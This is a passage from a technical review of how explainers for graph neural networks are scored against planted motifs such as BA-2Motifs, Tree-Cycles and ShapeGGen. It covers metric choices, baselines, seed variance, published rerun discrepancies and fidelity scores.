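*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* keeps the top 25% of nodes, edges or features in its experiments, rather than a fixed number, whatever the size of the motif. In the 26-edge graph, that is about seven edges, which gives the 5/8 in the table. In the 100-edge graph, it is 25 edges, so even a perfect ranking scores only 6/25, or 0.24. The flawed ranking also scores 0.24, because its top 25 edges include all six motif edges. If the motif were a triangle, the highest possible score would be 3/25. These scores are comparable between datasets only if the motif takes up a similar share of the graph in each.

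### Several valid answers

When a prediction has several valid explanations, the same paper scores the explainer's mask $M^p$ against each of them and keeps the best match:

$$\text{GEA}(\zeta, M^p) = \max_{M^g \in \zeta} \text{Jaccard}(M^g, M^p),$$

where GEA stands for graph explanation accuracy and $\zeta$ is the set of valid masks. In MUTAG, for example, a carbon ring with either NH₂ or NO₂ is a valid answer. Longa and colleagues apply the same rule to AUROC when several infection paths lead to a node.

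Suppose a graph contains two houses and either one is enough for the label. Under the best-match rule, a mask of exactly one house scores 1, and a mask of both scores 6/12 unless the benchmark also lists the pair as a valid answer. If the benchmark instead marks both houses as a single answer, a mask of one house scores only 6/12.

The rule also raises the scores of random explanations. Random edge scores get an AUROC of about 0.58 on average when the two houses hang from a 20-node tree, because only the better of the two scores counts. The average rises further with more valid answers. A random baseline is therefore informative only if the researcher applies the same rule to it.

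### Choosing the background and the target nodes

In node classification, most of the graph lies outside the receptive field of the node being explained. In Tree-Cycles, for example, suppose a six-node cycle is attached to the tree far from the root, the leaves, other cycles and any random edges. A three-layer network's prediction for the cycle node that connects to the tree can depend on 16 edges: six in the cycle, the connecting edge and nine in the tree.

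Scoring each edge only by its closeness to the node, without running the network, gets an AUROC of 40/60, or 0.67, among the 16 edges in the receptive field. Against all 975 edges of the graph, the same scores get 0.997, because the other 959 edges are all further away and rank last. Even random scores inside the receptive field, with zeros outside it, would get 0.995. An AUROC of 0.99 on a large graph may therefore show only that the explainer ranked edges inside the receptive field above those outside it.

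If a researcher explains only nodes inside motifs, the unsatisfactory masks for base nodes described earlier do not arise. But the correct answer then always surrounds the target, which favours any explainer that prefers nearby edges. The researcher also cannot tell whether the explainer finds houses where the network detected none.

### Averaging, converting and breaking ties

A researcher can compute AUROC for each graph and average the results, as Longa and colleagues do, or pool the edges of all graphs and compute it once. Pooling also compares motif edges in one graph with background edges in another. Suppose an explainer gives motif edges 0.9 and other edges 0.6 in one house graph, and 0.5 and 0.2 in a second. The AUROC is 1 in each graph but 0.75 after pooling, because the second graph's motif edges score below the first graph's background edges. Rescaling each mask to run from 0 to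 1 would fix this example. Averaging cannot include graphs without a motif, because they have no AUROC of their own, so a molecular benchmark such as B-XAIC needs another score for them.

To compare explainers that score edges with those that score nodes, Longa and colleagues give each node the average score of its edges. This conversion can change the result. Suppose an explainer gives the crossing edge of a house a score of 1 and all other edges 0. Its AUROC over edges is 0.58. After conversion, the two ends of the crossing edge score 1/3 and all other nodes score 0, so the AUROC over nodes is 0.70.

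Adding the edge scores at each node instead of averaging them would distort the result more. If every edge has the same score, each node's sum is proportional to its number of neighbours, so an uninformative edge mask would rank nodes by degree and score about 0.78.

Ties are common in masks like these. The formula in Groß and colleagues' paper counts only pairs in which the motif node scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as zero. Standard software counts a tie as half, so their reported values may not follow the printed formula. Under that formula, the crossing-edge mask would get 0.17 over edges instead of 0.58, and a constant mask would get 0 instead of 0.5. Ties can distort top-$k$ measures even more. If a file lists the motif's edges last, a constant mask can get a Jaccard of 0 or 1, depending on which end of the list the sorting routine takes first.

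*Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) reports a related problem with saliency maps, which score edges by the gradient of the output. On BA-Shapes, the maps' AUROC changed with the temperature of a sigmoid function applied to the scores. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which a sigmoid preserves, so in exact arithmetic the temperature would have no effect. Rounding is the likely cause, because at extreme temperatures a computer stores many different scores as the same number. The paper used the average AUROC over temperatures from $10^{-18}$ to $10^5$.

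### Leaving predictions out

Leaving out wrong predictions is easy to justify, but it changes the average score. Suppose a network's accuracy is 0.94, as on Tree-Grid, and an explainer averages 0.94 on the correct predictions and 0.5 on the wrong ones. Including the wrong ones lowers the explainer's average to 0.91. Leaving them out also means that two networks with different errors are compared on slightly different sets of graphs.

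Longa and colleagues also discard masks whose highest and lowest scores differ by less than 0.001, because they consider such masks uninformative. But a constant mask is the correct explanation for the edge counter, so this filter would discard correct answers. It can also raise an explainer's average substantially. If an explainer returns constant masks for 40 of 100 graphs and scores 0.94 on the other 60, the filter raises its average from 0.76 to 0.94.

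The ranking of explainers uses only the class that each combination of network and explainer explains best. An explainer that scores 0.94 on houses and 0.5 on cycles would be ranked with a score of 0.94. That makes sense if the network predicts "cycle" by default, but it hides the explainer's failure if the network actually detects cycles.

The split between training and test graphs matters less when the graphs are artificial. Some researchers score explanations on the training graphs, reasoning that an explanation should show what the network learned in training. Their networks have nearly the same accuracy on training and test graphs.

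### Rerunning PGExplainer and GNNExplainer

Published scores for the same explainer on the same dataset differ far more than any of these papers' error bars suggest. Sun, Valente and colleagues (2021) list high values for GNNExplainer in *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?*. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) ran both explainers with ten seeds each and got much lower values for GNNExplainer. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) covers Tree-Cycles and ran each of several settings of its training procedure ten times. The table gives AUROC over edges, except where marked as nodes.

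| Dataset and explainer | Sun and colleagues | Ten-seed rerun | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.742 ± 0.006 | 0.99 (*Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*) |
| Tree-Cycles, GNNExplainer | 0.948 | 0.540 ± 0.017 | 0.473–0.554 (*A Meta-Learning Approach*) |
| Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer | 0.875 | 0.714 ± 0.002 | |
| Tree-Cycles, PGExplainer | | 0.574 ± 0.021 | 0.821–0.918 (*A Meta-Learning Approach*) |
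| BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer | | 0.499 ± 0.001 | 0.82 ± 0.09, nodes (Groß and colleagues) |
| BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer | | 0.133 ± 0.045 | |

*Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* attributes both the 0.925 for BA-Shapes and the 0.882 that Sun and colleagues list for a gradient baseline to Ying and colleagues' original paper. Sun and colleagues may therefore have repeated published values rather than rerun the methods. When *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* retrained the model from scratch, GNNExplainer's score rose to 0.99.

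On Tree-Cycles, the original GNNExplainer score looks like the outlier, since two sets of reruns found scores near chance. For PGExplainer, the reruns disagree with each other. The papers differ in several ways, including the trained network and the explainer's settings, so the table cannot show which of these causes the differences in scores. Most of the reruns also come from papers that introduce a rival method, so there was little reason to tune the older ones.

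*A Meta-Learning Approach* changes one setting at a time. PGExplainer's average varies between 0.821 and 0.918, with no clear trend, as the number of GNNExplainer steps used in training the network goes from 10 to 80. The spread over ten runs is at most 0.007 at each setting. Two of the paper's tables include the same combination of settings, but PGExplainer scores 0.870 ± 0.011 in one and 0.900 ± 0.006 in the other, so small error bars evidently do not guarantee that repeating an experiment will give the same average.

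Omitting a stage of an explainer can affect its score even more. The ten-seed study reports that RG-Explainer, which uses reinforcement learning to build its subgraph step by step, always scores 0.5 on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid without pre-training.

PGExplainer's score of 0.133 on BA-2Motifs is strange, because an explainer that could not locate the motif at all would score 0.5. Reversing the ranking would give 0.867, so the explainer separates the motif from the base rather well but ranks it below the base. We can't tell from the score alone whether the explainer is at fault or the network relies on edges outside the motif. Groß and colleagues mention "known instabilities" of this benchmark and cite, among others, a 2021 replication of PGExplainer by Holdijk, Boon, Henckens and de Jong.

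On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer scores 0.499 over edges and 0.82 over nodes, but the two results come from different networks. Scoring nodes instead of edges may also have contributed to the difference, since adding up uninformative edge scores gives higher scores to nodes with many neighbours.

Random seeds can vary different parts of the experiment. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) supplies its trained networks with its code and measures seed variance with a single setting that controls the explainer's random numbers. In *LogicXGNN* (2025), three seeds affect the whole pipeline, including GNN training. The paper's own explanation method is deterministic, so any variation in its results comes from other parts of the pipeline.

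If the score changes between explainer seeds while the network stays fixed, the explainer is unstable. If it changes between trained networks, the explainer may still be correct, because the networks may use different evidence, as Fontanesi and colleagues' two-layer networks appeared to do. Running the explainer five times on each of five trained networks, 25 runs in all, would separate these two sources of variation.

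PGExplainer uses a single scoring network, so an unlucky seed affects it more than GNNExplainer, where the errors in separate masks tend to average out. This may be why the standard deviation on BA-2Motifs is 0.045 for PGExplainer and 0.001 for GNNExplainer.

### Baselines

A score of 0.94 is much less impressive if a method that ignores the network scores 0.93 than if it scores 0.5. Five baselines cover the most likely ways to find a motif without explaining the prediction.

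| Baseline | Example | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | AUROC 0.5, Jaccard at 6 about 0.14 in the 26-edge graph | the scoring rule is generous |
| Number of neighbours (degree) | about 0.78 for the nodes of a BA-2Motifs house | the motif is denser than the base |
| Distance to the target node | 0.67 for the Tree-Cycles node above | the targets sit inside the motifs |
| PageRank | among the best methods on the original node benchmarks | the motif is dense, close to the target, or both |
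| Same explainer, untrained network | depends on the explainer | the score owes little to training |

Random scores should give an average AUROC of 0.5, but the result varies a lot on a single graph. For the 26-edge example, the standard deviation is about 0.14, which falls to about 0.014 for an average over 100 graphs. A useless explainer can therefore score well above chance in a test on a handful of graphs. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* describes a random baseline that covers only edges touching the node being explained. If that node is inside a house motif, most of those edges belong to the motif, so even this random baseline would score above chance.

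Ranking edges by distance works better for some nodes than for others. In a six-node cycle, the edges within three steps of the node opposite the joining edge are exactly the edges of the cycle, so the ranking gets a perfect score for that node if the comparison also includes edges further away.

Personalized PageRank, which did very well on the node benchmarks, combines closeness to the target node with the density of the surroundings. Graph classification has no target node to restart from. PageRank then stays close to the degree baseline, because a random walk that never restarts visits the nodes of a connected undirected graph in proportion to their degree. A baseline that fits the dataset is worth adding, such as repeatedly deleting nodes with a single neighbour on BA-2Motifs.

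When a baseline scores high, a high score for an explainer is little evidence that it reports what the network does. On graphs where degree alone scores 0.78, an explainer that scores 0.94 could be reporting what the network does, or it could be relying partly on degree. If a baseline scores 1, a perfect score cannot distinguish a good explainer from that baseline.

Running the explainer on an untrained network tests it more directly. Chaszczewicz describes the image experiment that made this check well known. Researchers randomised the weights of image classifiers, or trained them on random labels, and tested whether the saliency maps changed. Only two of the methods fully passed, and most of the others gave maps that looked much the same as before. For some methods, numerical measures showed differences that people could not see, so the result depended partly on how the researchers compared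 the maps.

The comparison is simpler for planted motifs. The researcher runs the same explainer on the same graphs with random weights in place of the trained ones. If the AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.55, most of the score depends on what the network learned. If it falls only to 0.90, training contributed little, but the explainer may still be using the weights. An untrained network that sums over neighbours responds more strongly to nodes with many neighbours, and an explainer can report that correctly. Chaszczewicz makes the same point about images, where failing the check may reflect an architecture's strong bias for that particular task.

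A useful second check is to shuffle the labels "house" and "cycle" among the training graphs. The motif then no longer predicts the label, and a network can fit the labels only by memorising other details. An explainer that still marks the motif when applied to this network is probably responding to the motif's shape or density.

### What to state alongside a score

Without the following information, a reader cannot tell what a planted-motif score means:

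- the version of the dataset, what the mask marks, and which answers count as valid when there are several;
- the network's accuracy, and the evidence from edited graphs or a similar test that it uses the marked motif;
- the formula, including $k$, the treatment of ties, and any conversion between edges and nodes;
- which nodes or graphs the researcher explained, how many predictions or masks the researcher left out and why, and which edges form the background;
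- whether the score is an average over graphs or comes from pooled edges;
- how many seeds there were, whether they changed the network, the explainer or both, and how far the scores spread;
- the scores of the five baselines under exactly the same rules.

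## What comparisons on planted motifs have found

Most comparisons of explainers use one or two network architectures. Longa and colleagues used eight, so their scores also show how much the results depend on the choice of architecture. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2025. It covers ten explanation methods, or twelve if you count the node and edge versions of two gradient methods separately.

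Four of their six datasets are for graph classification. Three of them, Grid, Grid-House and House-Color, have the same tasks as Fontanesi and colleagues' BA2grid, GridHouse and HouseColors. The fourth, Stars, has three classes that depend on the number of star-shaped motifs. The two node-classification datasets are Shapes (their name for BA-Shapes) and the infection task described earlier.

They looked for the simplest version of each architecture that reached 95% training accuracy. GraphSAGE, which averages the neighbours' representations, and the Graph Attention Network, which takes a weighted average, never reached it on Grid, Grid-House or Stars. Without informative features, all nodes start identical, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector, so these networks cannot count neighbours. By the same argument, GraphSAGE should have failed on Shapes, but its accuracy there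 was 1.0, so the nodes in that version of the dataset probably had different features.

### One dataset, six networks

Six architectures remained on Grid. The Graph Convolutional Network (GCN) averages over neighbours with weights that depend on their degrees. Set2Set and MinCutPool use the same layers, but Set2Set pools the nodes with a learned recurrent network and MinCutPool merges them into clusters. A ChebNet layer combines information from several hops at once. The other two are GIN and GraphConv, which Fontanesi and colleagues also used. The table gives the AUROC over nodes. A dash marks a combination that has no score or that the researchers' filter removed.

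| Explainer | GCN | GIN | ChebNet | Set2Set | MinCutPool | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-Explainer | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.685 | 0.089 | – | 0.998 |
| Gradient, edges | 0.948 | – | 0.837 | 0.321 | – | 0.924 |
| Integrated Gradients, edges | 0.528 | – | 0.837 | 0.209 | – | 0.975 |
| SubgraphX | 0.648 | 0.698 | 0.897 | 0.823 | 0.698 | 0.858 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.735 | 0.327 | – | 0.449 | 0.813 | 0.667 |
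| PGExplainer | 0.407 | 0.295 | 0.935 | 0.703 | 0.771 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.876 | 0.789 | 0.697 | 0.660 | – | – |
| CAM | 0.837 | 0.211 | 0.239 | 0.657 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients, nodes | 0.364 | 0.108 | 0.423 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.097 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.486 | 0.484 | 0.486 | 0.487 |

Four different explainers come first across the six networks, so a study that tested only one network could have ranked any of the four first. RG-Explainer is almost perfect on GraphConv but almost completely wrong on Set2Set. GCN and Set2Set differ only in how they pool the nodes, and both classify at least 97% of the test graphs correctly, yet the edge gradient scores 0.948 on GCN and 0.321 on Set2Set.

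Longa and colleagues rank GCN as the easiest architecture to explain in graph classification and GIN as the hardest. They suggest that GCN's simple message passing helps, and that explainers may suit GCN because most researchers developed and tested them on it. GIN's difficulty surprises them because their version of it is about as simple as GCN. Part of the reason may be that GIN's average rank leaves out the two edge-gradient methods, which have no scores for GIN but are among the best on other architectures. GIN scores 0.972 with RG-Explainer.

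It isn't clear that these differences are due to architecture. The published tables give one score per combination and don't show how much scores vary between training runs. In the 2024 study by Fontanesi and colleagues, two-layer GINs trained on the same data seemed to rely on different evidence, so a second Set2Set network might give quite different scores from the first.

The ground truth in Grid also includes more nodes than a network needs to recognise the positive class. The base graphs contain no squares, so one square of the grid is enough. A faithful explanation of a network that detects single squares would cover four of the nine grid nodes and leave the other five tied with the background, giving an AUROC of 0.72. SubgraphX's AUROC of 0.698 for GIN could therefore reflect good explanations of such a network.

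The best pairings on the other datasets also involve several different explainers. On Grid-House, PGExplainer scores 0.978 and 0.968 on the two classes with MinCutPool, but only 0.452 and 0.336 with GIN. Integrated Gradients over edges scores 1.00 and 0.96 on House-Color with GraphConv. On Shapes, Grad-CAM scores between 0.97 and 1.00 with ChebNet, depending on the node's position in the house, and between 0.30 and 0.61 with GCN.

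### Scores far below chance

A score of 0.097 means that the explainer separated the grid from the background but ranked the grid lower. Integrated Gradients over nodes does this on most networks in the table, and more strongly on House-Color, where 11 of its 13 scores are below 0.1.

Fontanesi and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. On their version of the grid task, Integrated Gradients scored 0.863 with GIN and 0.904 with GraphConv, compared with 0.108 and 0.097 here, and it never scored below 0.947 on their coloured houses. A reversed sign in the calculation would explain this, for example if the method was applied to a quantity that falls as the network becomes more confident. Differences between the trained networks could also contribute, but they are unlikely to reverse the ranking on so many architectures.

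This matters for one of the study's general conclusions, that explainers that score edges do better in graph classification than those that score nodes. Longa and colleagues attribute this to several of the edge methods having been designed for graphs, whereas the node methods came from other fields. But there are only six node methods, and one of them, Integrated Gradients over nodes, would be among the best on House-Color if its scores were reversed.

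CAM may also be at a disadvantage, because the networks in this study have a hidden layer between the pooling and the output. CAM's scores add up to the network's output only if a single linear layer follows the pooling, so here it loses the property that made it trustworthy in the work of Fontanesi and colleagues. This could explain why CAM scores 0.211 with GIN in this study and 0.954 in theirs.

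PGM-Explainer scores within 0.02 of chance on every graph-classification dataset. It changes node features at random and fits a statistical model to the effects. This reveals little when the features are uninformative, but PGM-Explainer does no better on House-Color, where the colours matter.

### Disagreements about the same network

If two explainers give opposite rankings for the same network, at least one is wrong. For Set2Set on House-Color, PGExplainer scores 0.03 on blue houses and the edge gradient scores 0.95. Longa and colleagues argue that many networks are "lazy", treating one class as a default. If Set2Set treats blue as the default, the edge gradient's mask is misleading despite its high score. If Set2Set recognises blue houses, PGExplainer has failed. Editing the blue houses in the test graphs would show which is the case.

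Explanation methods with similarly high AUROCs can also disagree about which nodes matter most. For GIN on graphs with two stars, CAM scores 0.81 and Integrated Gradients 0.84. Within each star, CAM gives the centre the highest importance, while Integrated Gradients gives it the lowest. The centre is what makes the shape a star, but it is only one of 16 nodes, so it barely affects the AUROC.

The Stars networks don't follow the labelling rule. The researchers gave them graphs made only of one, two, three or four separate stars, and every network assigned all four graphs to the class for three or four stars. The stars alone are therefore not enough for the right answer, so the marked nodes are an incomplete explanation. The test doesn't prove that the networks ignore the stars in ordinary graphs, because the test graphs look nothing like the training data. No explainer scored above 0.73 on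 graphs with one star, or above 0.63 on graphs with three or four.

### SubgraphX leads on ShapeGGen

The other large comparison from this period, *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, used the ShapeGGen generator to test eight explainers. The table gives the Jaccard index for each explainer's top 25% of nodes or edges on the standard dataset, where the motif is a house.

| Explainer | Nodes, GIN | Nodes, GCN | Edges |
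|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.383 | 0.271 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.222 | 0.188 | – |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.165 | 0.117 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.190 | – |
| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.194 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.140 | – |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.133 | 0.133 | – |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.152 |
| Random | 0.148 | 0.075 | 0.135 |

According to the paper's text, SubgraphX is 146% more accurate than the other methods on average across ShapeGGen datasets. On this dataset, it is 92% more accurate than the average of the other seven with GIN and 141% more accurate with GCN. In absolute terms, most explainers score close to random, and for features none scores more than 0.025 above random.

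A random choice of nodes doesn't depend on the network, so the random scores in the two node columns should agree, but the score with GIN is twice the score with GCN. The reported errors are far too small to explain the gap, so something else about the two experiments must differ. Because of this gap, Integrated Gradients, PGM-Explainer and GNNExplainer are worse than random with GIN and better than random with GCN, even though their own scores are almost the same with both networks.

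A rough calculation gives a third estimate of the chance score. House nodes make up about 46% of the dataset. If that share also holds in the neighbourhoods of the explained nodes, a random quarter of the nodes has a Jaccard index of about 0.19, which would put the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and PGExplainer at chance. SubgraphX is clearly above all three estimates. Its score of 0.324 also understates its performance, because a perfect ranking would score only about 0.54 under the same assumption.

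But in Longa and colleagues' results for Shapes, which also concerns nodes near houses, SubgraphX scores between 0.48 and 0.51 for every architecture and every position in the house. GIN and GCN appear in both studies, so architecture is unlikely to explain the difference. Scores this close to 0.5 in all twelve cases suggest that the masks barely rank the nodes, perhaps because the settings produced very small subgraphs or because most nodes tied. The ShapeGGen ground truth also suits SubgraphX, since it marks every motif node within three hops of the target and SubgraphX returns a connected piece of that neighbourhood. A baseline that ranked nodes by distance from the target would show how much of SubgraphX's lead comes from this similarity.

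### Larger motifs and dissimilar neighbours

The same paper concludes that explainers fail on larger motifs and on heterophilic graphs, where connected nodes tend to have dissimilar features. Both conclusions are based on unfaithfulness, not on overlap with the motif. Unfaithfulness is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the network's prediction changes when only the top 25% of nodes, edges or features keep their original values. Explanations were 60% less unfaithful when the motif was a triangle instead of a house, and 56% more faithful when connected nodes had similar features.

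The first comparison is biased against the house motif. Triangle nodes make up about 25% of their dataset and house nodes about 46% of theirs, but the explainer keeps 25% of nodes in both. A perfect explainer could therefore keep nearly all the triangle nodes but only about half of the house nodes. The triangle dataset also has two equal classes, while the house dataset has a two-to-one split. The paper reports an average unfaithfulness of 0.7476 for houses, but its detailed results for node masks on the house dataset average about 0.48 with GIN and 0.58 with GCN.

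The heterophilic dataset has the same numbers of nodes, edges and houses as the standard one, and the generator changes only the features. According to the paper, dissimilar neighbours can make a GNN less accurate. Since it doesn't report how accurate these networks were, the drop in faithfulness could come from weaker networks as easily as from weaker explainers.

### Counterfactual explainers

Counterfactual explainers look for a small edit that changes the prediction. In September 2026, Villia and colleagues compared several of them on BA-2Motifs and three variants. Two variants add more motifs, and the third is the three-class version with broken motifs described earlier. The researchers measured motif proximity, which is the share of edits that touch the motif.

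CF² only removes edges, while the others can also add them. GCFExplainer looks for edits that work on many graphs, D4Explainer and RSGG-CE use generative models, and GIST uses a technique from image style transfer. The last two columns give the share of BA-2Motifs graphs whose prediction each method changed and the average number of edits it used.

| Explainer | BA-2Motifs | Broken motifs | Three motifs | Four motifs | Changed | Edits |
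|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| CF² | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 5.1 |
| GCFExplainer | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 4.3 |
| D4Explainer | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 36.7 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 8.5 |
| GIST | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 29.6 |

Random edits would score fairly high on this measure. If an edit counts as touching the motif when at least one end of the edge is a motif node, about 38% of all possible additions to a BA-2Motifs graph touch it, as do about 25% of possible deletions. RSGG-CE and GIST therefore do no better than random editing. GIST makes about 30 edits on average to graphs with only 25 or 26 edges.

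CF² does best overall, but its averages include only the graphs whose prediction it changed. Its score of 0.97 with four motifs covers 61% of the graphs. It scores 0.98 on Tree-Cycles but changed the prediction for only 35% of the nodes.

The baseline called "random" is an exhaustive search that tries combinations of up to two additions and two deletions until the prediction changes. It ranks first or second for motif proximity on three of the four datasets, although Villia and colleagues describe its proximity as low. On BA-2Motifs, one edit was enough to change the network's prediction for every graph, and in about 40% of the graphs that edit didn't touch the motif.

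This is close to the test with edited graphs proposed earlier, and the network doesn't pass it. A network that only counted edges would change its prediction after any addition to a cycle graph and any deletion from a house graph. About a third of those edits touch the motif, so an edge counter would score about 0.32 if the search tried them in random order. The actual score of 0.60 suggests that the network responds to both the motif and the rest of the graph. Some edits may have changed the prediction only because they produced unfamiliar graphs, for instance by cutting the base tree in two.

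With broken motifs, the search's proximity falls to 0.24, about the value for arbitrary deletions, possibly again because the network counts edges. A cycle graph has 25 edges and loses one when its motif is broken, so deleting any base edge changes the edge count as much as breaking the cycle does. The dataset was meant to test whether explainers can handle incomplete motifs, but the network may not be detecting them. An explainer that suggests deleting a base edge would then score lower even though it describes the network correctly.

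### Gradients, GNNExplainer and B-cos networks

Gradient methods, most of which came from image research, do at least as well as GNNExplainer in most of these comparisons. Longa and colleagues rank a plain gradient over edges best overall for graph classification and Grad-CAM best for node classification. On ShapeGGen, the plain gradient scores nearly twice as high as GNNExplainer for node masks. The search methods SubgraphX and RG-Explainer, which need more computation, beat gradients on some networks but not on others.

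The choice between nodes and edges often matters more than the choice of method. With GCN on Grid, the gradient scores 0.948 over edges but 0.608 over nodes. The node features in Grid carry no information, so a gradient with respect to them is not very informative.

GNNExplainer's published scores on BA-Shapes range from 0.742 to 0.99. The scores in Longa and colleagues' study alone vary more widely, from 0.61 to 1.00, depending on the architecture and the node's position in the house motif. The choice of network could therefore explain all of the disagreement between the published scores, although this study scores nodes and the others score edges. The very low scores on ShapeGGen are harder to compare because the dataset, the measure and the ground truth all differ.

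Groß and colleagues (2026) change the network instead of the explainer. In their B-cos GNNs, each unit computes

$$f_j(x) = \lVert x\rVert\,|c_j|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(c_j),$$

where $c_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the input $x$ and the unit's weight vector. A larger $B$ suppresses inputs that point in a different direction from the weights. Because the network adds up its messages and has no bias terms, its output for a given graph equals a matrix multiplied by the node features. Each feature's contribution is one term of that product, and the terms add up exactly to the output.

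This removes the bias terms, one of the faults that Faber and colleagues identified. Exact contributions still don't have to fall on the motif. For example, the exact node contributions in the edge counter score only about 0.78 against a house motif.

Groß and colleagues report that B-cos contributions agree better with the marked answer than explanations from GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients and GSAT, a self-explainable network that learns which edges to attend to. Their datasets include a regenerated version of BA-2Motifs with stricter node masks. But they applied GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients to an ordinary GIN instead of the B-cos network, so the higher score could mean either that the B-cos explanations are better or that the B-cos network relies more on the motif. Running Integrated Gradients on the B-cos network would help to distinguish these possibilities. GSAT may also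 have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers could not reproduce its published accuracy on all the datasets.

### Can the standard datasets still separate explainers?

Comparisons on planted motifs mostly cannot separate methods that score near the top of the scale. With ChebNet on Shapes, Grad-CAM scores 0.97, 1.00 and 0.99 on the three parts of the house, and RG-Explainer scores 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, so neither method is clearly better on these scores. If the base graphs in Grid are trees, the baseline that repeatedly deletes nodes with a single neighbour would score higher there than RG-Explainer's 0.998.

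Scores on these datasets vary enough to separate explanation methods, ranging from 0.089 to 0.998 on Grid. However, the ranking of methods changes with the network being explained, and a low score may be the correct result for a network that uses something other than the planted motif.

Small differences in the middle of the scale are hard to interpret too. On the regenerated BA-2Motifs, the Jaccard scores of GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients differed by 0.03. The scores vary so much between seeds that the difference would have to be about 0.16 to be reliably detectable with five seeds.

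Harder datasets leave more room for scores to improve, but the added difficulty should come from finding what determines the label. Scores on ShapeGGen are low partly because the mask includes houses that don't affect the label and because explainers may keep only a quarter of the nodes. Groß and colleagues select their datasets with a framework called RINGS, which excludes those that a network can solve without the graph's structure. BA-2Motifs rightly passes because the features alone don't reveal the class. But the number of edges is also part of the structure, so the check does not rule out a network that classifies graphs by counting edges.

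## Cross-checking with scores that need no ground truth

When an explanation scores low against the motif, fidelity scores can help show whether the explainer or the network is responsible, because they do not depend on the ground truth. To compute one, a researcher changes the graph according to the explanation, runs the trained network again and records how much its output changes. Unlike the hand-made edits described earlier, this works for any mask an explainer returns.

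### Removing the explanation or keeping nothing else

Let $R$ be the part of the graph $G$ that the explanation marks, and let $p(\hat y \mid G)$ be the probability that the network gives to its original prediction $\hat y$. The two basic scores are

$$\text{Fid}^{+} = \big|\,p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid G \setminus R)\,\big|, \qquad \text{Fid}^{-} = \big|\,p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid R)\,\big|.$$

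Fid+ estimates how necessary an explanation is by measuring how much the model's output changes when the explanation is removed. Fid− estimates how sufficient it is by measuring how much the output changes when only the explanation is kept. A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. Conventions differ. For example, *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses the probability of the true label and reports one minus the average Fid−, so that high values are good.

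Suppose a network gives a BA-2Motifs house graph a probability of 0.96 for "house". All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Mask | Probability after removing it | Fid+ | Probability after keeping only it | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six house edges | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| crossing edge only | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| six base edges | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| whole graph | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

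The house motif scores well on both necessity and sufficiency. The crossing edge is almost as necessary but far from sufficient. The whole graph is always perfectly sufficient but explains nothing, so a sufficiency score means little without the size of the mask.

The two hand-set networks from earlier show what the scores can detect when we know what evidence a network uses. The edge counter predicts "house" if the graph has more than 25.5 edges, and the second network predicts "house" if the motif has more than 5.5 edges. The table shows both networks' predictions for the same house graph. The crossing edge is one of the house's six edges, so removing it leaves five, and the second network predicts "cycle".

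| Mask | Edge counter, mask removed | Edge counter, only mask kept | Motif-edge network, mask removed | Motif-edge network, only mask kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six house edges | cycle | cycle | cycle | house |
| crossing edge only | cycle | cycle | cycle | cycle |
| six base edges | cycle | cycle | house | cycle |
| whole graph | cycle | house | cycle | house |

For the edge counter, every mask passes the necessity test, and only the sufficiency test reveals that the house is not the network's evidence.

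On a cycle graph, both networks predict "cycle" whatever the researcher deletes, because deletion can only lower the edge counts. Every mask is therefore sufficient and none is necessary, even though the second network uses the motif. So a low Fid+ for a network's default class is not evidence against the explainer.

### Graphs unlike any in training

The main objection to these scores is that both operations produce graphs unlike those the network was trained on. A BA-2Motifs house by itself has five nodes and six edges, while every training graph has 25 nodes and at least 25 edges. Deleting the six house edges leaves a 21-node tree and four isolated nodes. If the prediction changes, the operation may have removed evidence the network relied on, or the network may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar graph.

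Amara and colleagues show that this can badly confuse a comparison. They scored three reference masks alongside the explainers: the ground-truth mask, a random mask, and an inverted mask that marks everything except the ground truth. On all but one of the datasets with ground truth, the true mask had a faithfulness of only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On BA-2Motifs, the random mask scored highest of all.

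Both results have simpler possible explanations than random masks being good. A confident network would score 0.5 on two equal classes if it assigned every isolated motif to the same class, because half its predictions would flip. The edge counter does this because it does not use the motif, but a network that recognises houses could also do it if it fails on five-node graphs. The researchers also cut the explainers' masks to the ten highest-scoring edges but left the reference masks, including the random one, whole. A random mask gives nearly every edge a positive score, so it keeps much more of the graph.

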